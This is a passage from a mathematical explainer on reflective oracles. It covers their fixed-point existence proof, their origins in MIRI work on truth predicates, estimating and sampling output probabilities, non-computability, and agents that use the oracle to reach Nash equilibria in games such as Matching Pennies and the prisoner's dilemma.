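The graph of the correct probability of answering 1 against *x* is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at *x* = 1/2, and a horizontal line at height 0. A fixed point is where this graph meets the diagonal, since the two probabilities are equal there. The diagonal crosses the graph halfway down the drop. For an oracle that can't randomise, only the end points of the drop remain, at heights 0 and 1, and the diagonal passes between them.

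Kakutani's theorem no longer applies if the oracle can't randomize at equality. If the oracle can answer either 0 or 1 but nothing in between, the set of permitted answers isn't convex, because it lacks their average, 1/2. Requiring one particular answer at equality, such as 1, makes the set convex, but the graph is then not closed. As *x* approaches 1/2 from above, the correct answer stays at 0, but at 1/2 it becomes 1. A closed graph requires both 0 and 1 to be acceptable at equality, and convexity then requires every probability between them to be acceptable.

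No proof can show that an oracle with only fixed answers exists, because the contrarian alone rules one out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical framework for learning among several agents, makes the same point. The table for *M*₁ and *M*₂ also rules out such an oracle, since it covers every combination of fixed answers about them.

A weaker definition could let the probability of answering 1 fall gradually from 1 to 0 across a narrow band around *p*. Each candidate could then have a single correction that changes continuously with the candidate, so a simpler, Brouwer-style theorem would be enough. But the oracle would still have to randomise, and it could give wrong answers about probabilities close to *p*.

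### From truth predicates to oracle machines

This use of a fixed-point theorem came from mathematical logic. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of the liar paradox. Paul Christiano proposed assigning probabilities to sentences instead, and letting the language refer to those probabilities.

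Christiano developed the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits him with the original idea. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the resulting paper and called its result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Under the paper's reflection principle, if a sentence's probability lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. As with a reflective oracle, the system can place its own probabilities within arbitrarily narrow ranges, but the principle doesn't require it to know their exact values.

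Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* combined this principle with the way game theory uses randomised strategies. It introduced a function θ that takes two sentences, φ and ψ, which can't both be true and may refer to θ. The function returns 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is.

The sentences must also meet the topological condition that any true sentence stays true under small enough changes to θ. "This probability is greater than 1/2" can meet the condition because a probability above 1/2 stays above it after a small enough change, but "this probability is exactly 1/2" can become false after an arbitrarily small change. Fallenstein used the condition to prove that the graph is closed, just as the later proof uses strict inequalities.

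That construction used set theory and assumed an axiom beyond the standard ones. Christiano commented that few people could follow it in this form and suggested using oracle machines instead. He had discussed such a version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Their oracle would take a machine and a whole number *n* and return a possibly random estimate. The estimate would be within 1/*n* of the range from the machine's probability of outputting 1 to one minus its probability of outputting 0.

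Fallenstein adopted oracle machines but had the oracle answer a question about a threshold instead of giving an estimate. *Multibit reflective oracles*, which followed further discussion with Christiano, introduced the query/eval pair and the rules for single steps in January 2015. The paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used the same method later that year.

### Choosing some answers in advance

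The second part of that paper's theorem is stronger than the claim that a reflective oracle exists. For any oracle *O* and any set *R* of queries, there is an oracle *O*′ that meets the conditions for every query in *R* and answers all other queries with the same probabilities as *O*.

The only change to the proof is that, for each query outside *R*, the rule for query′ sets the entry to the probability that *O* gives. These entries are constant, so they don't affect convexity or the closed graph, and the theorem still applies. If *R* contains every query, the result is a reflective oracle.

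For example, let *R* contain only the query about *M*₁, and suppose *O* answers 1 about *M*₂ with probability 0.8. *M*₁ then outputs 1 with probability 0.8, so *O*′ must always answer 1 about it. *M*₂ then always outputs 0, so the chosen answers about *M*₂ are often wrong. The theorem permits this because that query is outside *R*.

The theorem is more useful when the answers chosen in advance are already consistent. For example, a machine that asks the oracle about itself and outputs the answer has the consistent values 0, 1/2 and 1. We can choose one of these values in advance and let *R* contain all other queries. The theorem then gives correct answers to every query in *R*, and the chosen answer is also correct because the machine depends on no other query. Each of the three values therefore occurs in some reflective oracle.

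Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to games with several equilibria and find that each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Replying to a comment on the 2014 post, Fallenstein wrote that the question of which equilibrium the players choose "gets outsourced to the oracle".

### What the proof leaves open

The proof gives no reason to prefer one reflective oracle to another, and some contain information that no program could compute. If a program never stops and never queries the oracle, its completion is arbitrary for each input, so the oracle's answers about it at threshold 1/2 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on can match any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Wyeth and colleagues conclude from this kind of freedom that not every reflective oracle is limit computable.

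The proof is also non-constructive, meaning it shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find one. Wyeth and colleagues write that after the 2015 proof, the completed probabilities looked as if they might lie outside the arithmetic hierarchy, which roughly corresponds to all the finite levels of halting oracles from the first section. Fallenstein and colleagues could already construct the answers for certain finite sets of queries by solving a game. Leike and colleagues later gave a constructive proof for the full set of queries, using a search whose successive guesses converge to a reflective oracle.

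## What machines with the oracle can and cannot work out

A single query to the oracle indicates whether a machine's output probability is above or below a threshold. By using each answer to choose the next threshold, a machine with the oracle can find this probability to any accuracy for any machine that also has the oracle.

### Estimating a probability

Suppose that *M* always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A second machine, *B*, has *M*'s text and must find this probability. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly queries the oracle about *M* at the midpoint of the remaining range.

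| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the range, so it is about a thousandth wide after ten queries and about a millionth wide after twenty. Wyeth and colleagues use this method, called binary search, to prove that completed probabilities are estimable for any machine with access to the oracle. *B* can therefore choose the accuracy in advance.

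*B* only copies *M*'s text into queries and never runs *M*, so it does the same amount of work whether *M* takes a second or a billion years. For the same reason, the search still works if *M* queries the oracle about *B*, or if *M* and *B* are the same machine. If *M* sometimes runs forever, the search converges to *M*'s completed probability.

The search may query the exact value. For example, if *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.25, the oracle can answer either 1 or 0 when the search queries 0.25. If it answers 1, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.5, every later answer is 0, and the range shrinks towards 0.25 from above. If it answers 0, the range shrinks towards 0.25 from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that such a search is partly random but still converges to the right value.

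Two searches at the same accuracy can therefore return slightly different estimates. This could cause errors in a program that needs the same number at several points in a calculation. Kusum avoids this by having the program store and reuse each estimate.

### Copying behaviour without running the machine

A machine can also output 1 with exactly *M*'s completed probability by using the moving-threshold procedure described earlier. The procedure stops after each query with probability 1/2, so it eventually stops with probability 1 and makes two queries on average.

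This procedure can succeed where direct simulation fails. For example, two Matching Pennies players that run each other's code never stop. If each instead uses the procedure to sample from the other's output distribution and plays to win against that sample, both stop almost at once, and each plays heads with probability 1/2.

The same method handles a machine that would otherwise call itself forever. Suppose a machine on input *n* outputs the opposite of its own output on input *n* + 1. If it ran itself directly, it would have to compute its output on *n* + 1, then on *n* + 2, and so on. If it uses the oracle to sample that output instead, it stops on every input. As *n* increases, its probability of outputting 1 must alternate between some value *a* and 1 − *a*, where *a* depends on the choice of oracle.

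Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to any probability that a machine can estimate, including one calculated from several other machines' probabilities. The machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly and reads the results as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, it narrows the range that contains the target probability. It stops when the random number must lie outside this range, whatever its remaining digits are, and outputs 1 if the number is below the range and 0 if it is above.

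The random number falls below a target of 0.3 with probability 0.3, so the output has the right distribution. The machine would run forever only if the random number equalled the target, which has probability 0.

Combining, averaging or adjusting estimates in this way produces another oracle machine that always stops, and any machine can query the oracle about it. Kusum uses this to build new predictors by revising some of an existing predictor's forecasts and keeping the rest.

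### A complete list and its diagonal

Call a function *g* oracle-computable if some oracle machine always stops and, for each whole number *n*, outputs 1 with probability *g*(*n*). SamEisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, used the sampling procedure to prove that a single oracle-computable function of two numbers, *f*(*i*, *n*), lists every such *g*, meaning that for each *g* there is a number *i* such that *f*(*i*, *n*) = *g*(*n*) for all *n*.

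The diagonal argument shows that no ordinary program can do the same for ordinary programs that always stop. If *f* were such a list, with *f*(*i*, *n*) as the output of program *i* on input *n*, then the program that computes *f*(*n*, *n*) + 1 would be on the list at some number *i*. Then *f*(*i*, *i*) would equal *f*(*i*, *i*) + 1, which is impossible.

This argument fails for programs that are allowed to run forever. A universal machine lists all of them, and the diagonal program never stops when given its own number, instead of producing a contradiction. SamEisenstat quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who called this "a kind of miracle". The reflective version is stranger because every program on the list always produces an output.

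The construction numbers all oracle machines and computes *f*(*i*, *n*) by applying the sampling procedure to machine *i* with input *n*. The procedure always stops. If machine *i* computes *g*, the procedure outputs 1 with probability at least *g*(*n*) and 0 with probability at least 1 − *g*(*n*). These bounds add up to 1, so the probabilities must equal them, and *f*(*i*, *n*) = *g*(*n*).

Let *D* be the machine that takes a number *n*, draws a sample that is 1 with probability *f*(*n*, *n*), and outputs the opposite. *D* always stops, so it is on the list at some number *d*. On input *d*, it outputs 1 with probability *f*(*d*, *d*), by the definition of *f*, and with probability 1 − *f*(*d*, *d*), because it reverses the sample. These must be equal, so *f*(*d*, *d*) = 1/2, and *D* outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability on input *d*. The same equation has no solution in the classical argument,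 where each entry must be 0 or 1.

As with the contrarian *R*, there is no contradiction, because *D* reverses a single sample and its entry on the list gives only a probability.

Suppose instead that *D* draws two samples and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Its probability *a* of outputting 1 must then satisfy *a* = 1 − *a*², which gives about 0.618. In general, if *D* turns its own probability *a* into a new probability *h*(*a*) by a continuous rule, the resulting probability satisfies *a* = *h*(*a*).

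SamEisenstat extends this to several probabilities at once and recovers Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but acknowledges that the derivation is circular, since the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The post's title refers to Scott Garrabrant's problem about topological spaces, which is named after William Lawvere's general form of the diagonal argument. SamEisenstat claims to answer the problem "in spirit", using computability instead of topology, and leaves the topological questions open.

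### Outcomes and exact values

Some rules have no fixed point. For example, suppose *D* must output 1 with certainty if its own probability of outputting 1 is at most 1/2, and 0 with certainty if it is higher. No probability is consistent with this rule, so no oracle machine can carry it out. *D* would need a definite answer from the oracle when the probability is exactly 1/2, but the oracle may answer at random in that case.

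Wyeth and colleagues say that this randomness prevents a machine from determining the value exactly, and a short diagonal argument confirms this. Suppose a machine *Q* always stops and can judge whether any other machine that always stops outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. *Q* may be random, as long as it outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2 when this is true and below 1/2 when it is false. Asking the oracle whether *Q* outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2 then always gives the right answer.

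Suppose a machine *Q* with access to the oracle could always determine whether a given oracle machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Then a machine *Z* could run *Q* on its own source code, output 1 if *Q* answers "yes", and output the result of a fair coin toss if *Q* answers "no". If *Z*'s probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, *Q* answers "yes" and *Z* always outputs 1, so the probability is 1. If it is anything else, *Q* answers "no" and *Z* tosses the coin, so the probability is 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so *Q* can't exist.

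However, a machine can confirm that two probabilities differ. If *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.50001, a query at 0.500005 returns 1, which rules out 1/2. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the machine can keep ruling out other values but can never rule out all of them.

The oracle also doesn't reveal the result of a particular random event. Fallenstein and colleagues describe it as providing the probability distribution of another machine's outputs. A machine that tries to guess the next output of *D* with input *d* will be right half the time, however many queries it makes. Drawing a sample doesn't help, because the sample is independent of *D*'s actual output.

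Even when all the randomness comes from the oracle, a machine's code and the full list of the oracle's probabilities may not determine its next output. The contrarian machine, for example, tosses no coins, but each of its calls to the oracle receives a fresh random answer. If a program involves no randomness and eventually outputs 0 or 1, its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, so one query at 1/2 reveals its output.

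### Finding a reflective oracle by successive guesses

The constructive proof by Leike and colleagues uses an ordinary program that puts all possible queries in a fixed order and works in levels. A candidate oracle at level *k* gives each of the first *k* queries a probability that the answer is 1. Each probability must be a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, so every level has finitely many candidates. Level 1 has three, because its one query can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Level 2 has 25, because it has two queries with five possible probabilities each.

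To test a candidate, the program works out how machines would behave with it, under rules that err on the side of no output:

- A run ends without output if it takes more than *k* steps, or if the machine makes a query that isn't among the first *k*.
- If the candidate assigns a query the value *v*, a call returns 1 with probability *v* − 1/2ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − *v* − 1/2ᵏ. Otherwise, the run ends without output. A negative result counts as zero.

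(The margin of 1/2ᵏ is the one that Wyeth and colleagues use. Leike and colleagues state half that margin in their definition, but their proof needs the wider one.)

These rules can only remove output, so if the candidate is close to a reflective oracle, the resulting probabilities are lower bounds on the real ones. The candidate passes if it meets the definition's two conditions with these bounds in place of the real probabilities. For each query about *M* at threshold *p*, the value must be 1 if the bound for output 1 is above *p*, and 0 if the bound for output 0 is above 1 − *p*. The program can check this in finite time because each run lasts at most *k* steps.

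Suppose the contrarian *R*'s query about itself at threshold 1/2 is the first on the list, and *R* needs five steps to finish. Up to level 4, *R* has too few steps to output anything, so every value passes. At level 5, the values are multiples of 1/32 and the margin is 1/32.

| Value for the query about *R* | Bound for output 1 | Bound for output 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/32 | 17/32 | 13/32 | Fails, because the value would have to be 1 |
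| 15/32 | 16/32 | 14/32 | Passes |
| 16/32 | 15/32 | 15/32 | Passes |
| 17/32 | 14/32 | 16/32 | Passes |
| 18/32 | 13/32 | 17/32 | Fails, because the value would have to be 0 |

All values further from 1/2 fail as well. At level 10, the only values that pass are 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024.

The program has to connect the levels so that its guesses converge. A candidate at level *k* + 1 extends one at level *k* if none of their shared values differ by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The program picks a candidate, looks for an extension that passes the test, then for an extension of that, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back a level and tries another candidate.

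For the query about *R*, a program that starts with the smallest values chooses 0 at each of the first four levels. At level 5, it can move only as far as 1/32, which fails, so it backtracks. It eventually reaches the sequence 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32, which passes, and can continue with 31/64, 63/128 and so on towards 1/2, the only value that *R* allows.

The search can always continue because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's probabilities to the nearest permitted values gives a candidate at each level, and each of these candidates passes and extends the previous one. The algorithm is fully explicit, but the proof that it works relies on the non-constructive existence theorem.

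Each level has finitely many candidates, so the program can return to it only finitely often, and its choice there eventually becomes final. The final values for any one query change less and less from level to level, so they converge.

The limit is also reflective. As *k* grows, the margin shrinks and the runs get longer, so the lower bounds rise towards the real output probabilities. If *M* outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the bound exceeds *p* at some level. From that level on, the test forces the value for that query to be 1, so the limit is 1, as the definition requires. The same reasoning covers answers of 0.

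Wyeth and colleagues add tests to the search. As the threshold rises, the values for a machine must never increase, and at most one of them may lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, this gives each output a single crossover value. Another test requires the crossover values for all outputs to add up to 1, so the search also works for machines with more than two outputs.

As with other limit computations, no program can tell in general when a choice has become final. In the example, nothing at level 4 shows that the value 0 for *R* is about to fail. The search is also far too slow to use, because there are about 39 million candidates at level 5 and more than 10³⁰ at level 10.

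### Why the oracle does not decide halting

The oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, so it might seem to reveal whether a program stops. For example, a machine could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, stopping with output 1 if it finds one. We could then query the oracle about that machine at threshold 1/2.

If the search stops, the machine outputs 1 with certainty and the oracle must answer 1. If the search never stops, the machine outputs nothing, and the completion can be anything from 0 to 1. An answer of 0 would therefore prove that the search never stops, but we couldn't tell from an answer of 1 whether it stops.

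Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer machine can succeed with every reflective oracle. Their proof uses a new kind of contrarian, *C*, which tries to compute the probability, *x*, that the oracle would answer 1 to the query about *C* at threshold 1/2, rather than querying the oracle about itself. It computes *x* to within 1/3, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

If *C* could do this in finite time and without randomness, it would always produce the same output, so *x* would have to be 0 or 1. If *x* is 1, the estimate is at least 2/3 and *C* outputs 0, so the oracle should answer 0. If *x* is 0, the estimate is at most 1/3 and *C* outputs 1, so the oracle should answer 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the computation is impossible.

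Therefore, no reflective oracle is computable. If an ordinary program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, *C* could use that program.

*C* could instead estimate *x* by making 101 calls with the same query and counting the answers, but the estimate would be random. If *C* outputs 0 when most answers are 1, and 1 when most are 0, the consistent solution is *x* = 1/2. The majority is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *C* outputs each with probability 1/2.

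Now suppose that a machine *H* could decide halting with any reflective oracle. *H* always stops, and for every ordinary program it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Let *O* be the limit-computable reflective oracle that the search produces. A query to *O* about *H* at threshold 1/2 returns a correct verdict on halting with certainty, so it works as a halting oracle.
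2. An ordinary program produces guesses that converge to *x*. For each guess in turn, *C* writes a program that looks for a later guess more than 1/3 away, and uses step 1 to find out whether that program halts. Since the guesses converge, *C* eventually reaches one for which it doesn't. That guess is within 1/3 of *x*.
3. *C* has now computed *x* to within 1/3 in finite time. Every answer it used was certain, so there was no randomness. This is the computation that was shown to be impossible, so *H* can't exist.

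The requirement that *H* always stops is essential, although Leike and colleagues leave it out of their statement. Without it, a machine that runs the given program and outputs 1 if the program halts would meet their condition, since it outputs 1 with probability 0 for any program that never halts.

The proof applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle, but other reflective oracles can contain more information. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with *some* reflective oracle. For example, if a machine never stops, its completion can output 1 on input *n* with probability 1 if ordinary program number *n* halts, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. Asking the oracle whether the machine outputs 1 on input *n* with probability above 1/2 then determines whether program *n* halts.

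This doesn't contradict the theorem, because step 2 fails. No ordinary program produces guesses that converge to such an oracle, so a halting oracle isn't enough to compute this oracle's probabilities. Even this oracle can't decide whether machines that use it halt, for the reason given earlier.

### What "without computational limits" means

A machine with a reflective oracle can use one query to get the result of any ordinary program that eventually outputs 0 or 1, even if the program takes a billion years to run. This guarantee doesn't extend to computations that may never finish. The table compares three kinds of machine, with a limit-computable reflective oracle in the last column.

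| Task | Ordinary program | Program with a halting oracle | Machine with the reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any ordinary program halts | No | Yes | No |
| Estimate completed output probabilities for all machines of its own kind | No | No | Yes |
| Decide whether a machine of its own kind outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 | No | No | No |

A program with a halting oracle can calculate all of this reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any accuracy, by the method in step 2, but a program with this reflective oracle can't calculate all of the halting oracle's answers. The reflective oracle is therefore not the most powerful of the three, though the second row might suggest it is. It can evaluate its own class because it doesn't have to give a definite answer at the threshold and can fill in missing outputs in any way. Wyeth and colleagues accordingly place machines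 with this oracle between two familiar classes. These machines can produce every distribution that an ordinary program can estimate, and some others, but their probabilities for the next symbol are always limit-computable.

Which other distributions are available depends on the oracle. Every reflective oracle adds something, because the argument about *C* also shows that no ordinary program can estimate SamEisenstat's list *f*. But two oracles may fill in missing outputs differently and so add different things. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any single distribution that ordinary programs cannot produce is available with every reflective oracle.

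## Agents that decide inside the world they reason about

To play Matching Pennies well, a player needs to know how likely the opponent is to choose heads. A machine with a reflective oracle can find this out without running the opponent's code. Fallenstein and colleagues used this ability to define an agent that makes the best available choice in a world that may contain other agents like itself. The agent needs to query the oracle only once when it has two actions to choose from.

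### The world program

A world program, *W*, is an oracle machine that simulates an environment and returns a description of what happens. The agent's decision procedure is another oracle machine, *A*, which *W* runs as part of the simulation. In the 2015 paper's simplest example, *W* returns "$20" if *A* outputs 0 and "$15" if *A* outputs 1.

An agent that is unsure which world it lives in can assign a probability to each of several candidate world programs. *W* can pick a candidate at random with those probabilities and run it. This random choice represents the agent's uncertainty, so the rest of the construction still needs only one world program, *W*.

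Running *W* shows only what happens when the agent takes its actual action. To compare actions, the agent also needs to know what would happen if it took a different one. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore assume a second program, the counterfactual world program *W*\*, which takes the action as an input. In the example, *W*\*(0) returns "$20" and *W*\*(1) returns "$15". *W*\* must return the same outcome as *W* when its input is the output of *A*.

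Causal decision theory evaluates each action by the consequences it causes. It recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a robot, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest simulating the world twice, with the signal from its decision-making component replaced first by 0 and then by 1.

The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Rescaling utilities to fit this range doesn't change which action is best.

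### Deciding with one query

The agent could run *W*\*(0) and *W*\*(1) many times and compare the average utilities. But if the world contains a second agent that does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither agent ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this with a machine *E* that works as follows:

1. Run *W*\*(1) once and let *u*(1) be the utility of the outcome.
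2. Run *W*\*(0) once and let *u*(0) be the utility of the outcome.
3. Output 1 with probability (*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference *u*(1) − *u*(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result always gives a valid probability. The agent *A* queries the oracle about *E* at threshold 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns, without ever running *E*.

This works because *E* outputs 1 with probability (*U*(1) − *U*(0) + 1)/2, averaged over all its randomness, where *U*(1) and *U*(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions. If action 1 is better, this probability is above 1/2 and a reflective oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, it is below 1/2 and the oracle must answer 0. If the actions are equally good, it is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal.

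Conversely, if the agent always takes an optimal action, the oracle's answers about *E* at threshold 1/2 are correct.

In the example, let an outcome's utility be its dollar amount divided by 20, so $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. *E* then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0 and receives $20.

The method also handles risky actions. Suppose action 0 pays $15 for certain, while action 1 pays $20 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. A single run of *E* samples only one outcome of the gamble. If the gamble wins, *E* outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and if it loses, *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.125. Overall, *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525. The oracle answers 1, which is correct because the gamble is worth $16 on average.

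*E* stops even if the world contains other agents of this kind. Running *W*\* also runs their programs, but each program only makes one query and outputs the answer. An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then compare the better one with action 2, and so on.

### Several agents in one world

Now suppose a world contains *n* agents, each with two actions. Let *F* be the program that takes one action from each agent and returns the outcome. Agent *i*'s counterfactual world program runs *F* on a chosen action for agent *i* and the actions that the other agents' real programs output. Each agent has a utility function *u*ᵢ and a machine *E*ᵢ, and chooses its action using the oracle's answer about *E*ᵢ at threshold 1/2.

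These programs refer to one another in a circle. *E*₁ contains the text of agent 2's program, which contains the text of *E*₂, which contains the text of agent 1's program. The recursion theorem from the first section makes this possible, because each program needs only instructions for writing out the others.

For a given oracle, the agents are playing a game in the usual sense. When they take particular actions, agent *i*'s payoff is the expected utility of the outcome that *F* returns. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* takes action 1. In game theory, this probability is the agent's mixed strategy. A set of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own. When there are two actions, this means that for each player:

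- If action 1 pays more than action 0 against the others' strategies, then *s*ᵢ = 1.
- If action 1 pays less, then *s*ᵢ = 0.
- If they pay the same, *s*ᵢ can be any probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their *n* queries.

First, agent *i* outputs whatever the oracle answers about *E*ᵢ, so *s*ᵢ is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query.

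Second, when *E*ᵢ runs the other agents' programs, each of those agents takes action 1 with the same probability as in the real world. Their actions are independent because calls to the oracle are independent. The expected utility that *E*ᵢ assigns to an action therefore equals the action's true expected utility against the others' strategies.

Third, *E*ᵢ therefore outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher payoff, below 1/2 if it has the lower payoff, and exactly 1/2 if the payoffs are equal. The oracle is reflective on this query if *s*ᵢ is 1 in the first case, 0 in the second, and any value in the third. The same three conditions define a Nash equilibrium, so the oracle is reflective on every agent's query exactly when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

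Since reflective oracles exist, these agents always play an equilibrium in a world with such an oracle. The result covers any game with rational payoffs, because *F* can return the list of actions and each agent's utility function can turn that list into a payoff.

The independence of the calls matters. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, notes from a workshop in May 2015, considers oracles whose answers to different queries may be correlated. Agents that reason causally then reach a "joint Nash equilibrium", in which each agent ignores any correlation between its own action and the others'. In Matching Pennies, such an oracle could make the first player play heads and the second tails half the time, and the reverse the other half. Both actions look equally good to each agent because its opponent plays heads with probability 1/2, but the first player, who wins only when the pennies match, loses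 every time.

### Three games

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Agent 1 wins if the choices match, so it wins with probability *s*₂ if it plays heads and 1 − *s*₂ if it plays tails. *E*₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability (*s*₂ − (1 − *s*₂) + 1)/2 = *s*₂. Agent 2 wins if the choices differ, so by the same calculation *E*₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*₁.

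These are the same equations as for the machines *M*₁ and *M*₂ in the section on existence, so the only solution is again *s*₁ = *s*₂ = 1/2.

Game theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy is a real act of randomising or a description of the opponents' uncertainty about a player's choice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). With a reflective oracle, the randomness is real, but no agent tries to be unpredictable. Each agent asks the oracle which action is better and acts on the answer.

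Suppose that agent 1 now gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails. *E*₁ then outputs 1 with probability 0.75 *s*₂ + 0.25, which equals 1/2 only if *s*₂ = 1/3. Agent 2's payoffs haven't changed, so *s*₁ is still 1/2. The new payoffs make heads more attractive to agent 1, but only agent 2's behaviour changes. This is normal for mixed equilibria, in which each player's odds must leave the other player indifferent. Here the odds come from the consistency of the oracle's answers, rather than from agent 2 trying to keep agent 1 indifferent, which would be a strange way to make a decision.

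Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with self-ratification, which the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best choice once the agent treats the fact that it will choose that action as evidence. When players can predict each other accurately, heads fails this test for the player who wants to match, because choosing heads is evidence that the opponent has predicted heads and will play tails. Tossing a fair coin to decide passes the test.

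In a pure coordination game, both agents get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, as when two drivers have to choose the same side of the road. *E*₁ outputs 1 with probability *s*₂, and *E*₂ with probability *s*₁. If *s*₂ is above 1/2, both agents always take action 1. If it is below 1/2, both always take action 0. If it is exactly 1/2, *s*₁ must be 1/2 too. The solutions for (*s*₁, *s*₂) are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). The agents get 1 in the first two cases and 1/2 on average in the third.

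In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Let action 1 be cooperation and action 0 be defection, with the following payoffs for agents 1 and 2:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Cooperating lowers agent 1's payoff by exactly 1/3 in either column, so *E*₁ outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, whatever *s*₂ is. The same is true of *E*₂. The oracle must therefore answer 0 to both queries, so both agents defect and get 1/3 each instead of the 2/3 they would get by both cooperating.

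Perfect knowledge of each other's behaviour does not help the agents. A commenter on *Topological truth predicates* asked whether the framework would lead to mutual defection in the symmetric version of this game. Fallenstein said it would, and added, "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature."

### From games back to oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. For certain finite sets of queries, they construct a game in which every Nash equilibrium gives correct answers to every query in the set. The forum post *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, which announced a draft of the paper, traces the idea of an equivalence to an earlier comment by the post's author.

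The set must meet two conditions. Its machines may call the oracle only on queries in the set, and there must be a number *B* such that no machine makes more than *B* calls in one run. The second condition excludes the machine *L*, which can repeat its query forever.

Each query gets a main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. For a query about *M* at threshold *p*, the main player receives a payoff of *p* for playing 0, and its expected payoff for playing 1 should equal the probability that *M* outputs 1. It will then play 1 if that probability is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

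The difficulty is setting the payoff for playing 1. For example, the contrarian *R* queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the main player's own action counted as the answer *R* receives, playing 1 would make *R* output 0, which would pay 0, while playing 0 would pay 1/2. The player would therefore always play 0, but an oracle that always answers 0 about *R* is wrong.

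The construction therefore adds a copy player, whose action counts as the answer that *R* receives. Playing 1 now gives the main player a payoff of 1 if the copy plays 0, and 0 otherwise. If both players play 1 with probability *s*, the main player's expected payoff is 1 − *s* for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0. The only equilibrium is *s* = 1/2, which is the correct probability for *R* to receive the answer 1.

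An auxiliary player forces the copy to use the same probability as the main player. The payoffs of the copy and the auxiliary are:

- The copy receives 1 if its action matches the auxiliary's, and 0 otherwise.
- The auxiliary receives 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

Let *c* be the probability that the copy plays 1. The auxiliary earns *c*(1 − *s*) on average by playing 0 and (1 − *c*)*s* by playing 1, so playing 0 earns it *c* − *s* more. If *c* is greater than *s*, the auxiliary always plays 0. The copy then does best by always playing 0 too, which makes *c* = 0 and contradicts *c* > *s*. If *c* is less than *s*, the auxiliary always plays 1. The copy then does best by always playing 1, which makes *c* = 1 and contradicts *c* < *s*. So *c* must equal *s* at any equilibrium.

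A machine that makes several calls needs a separate copy for each, because the answers are independent. The third machine in the section on the definition queries itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Its game has one main player, two copies and two auxiliaries. The main player gets (1 − *s*)² for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0, so *s* is again about 0.293.

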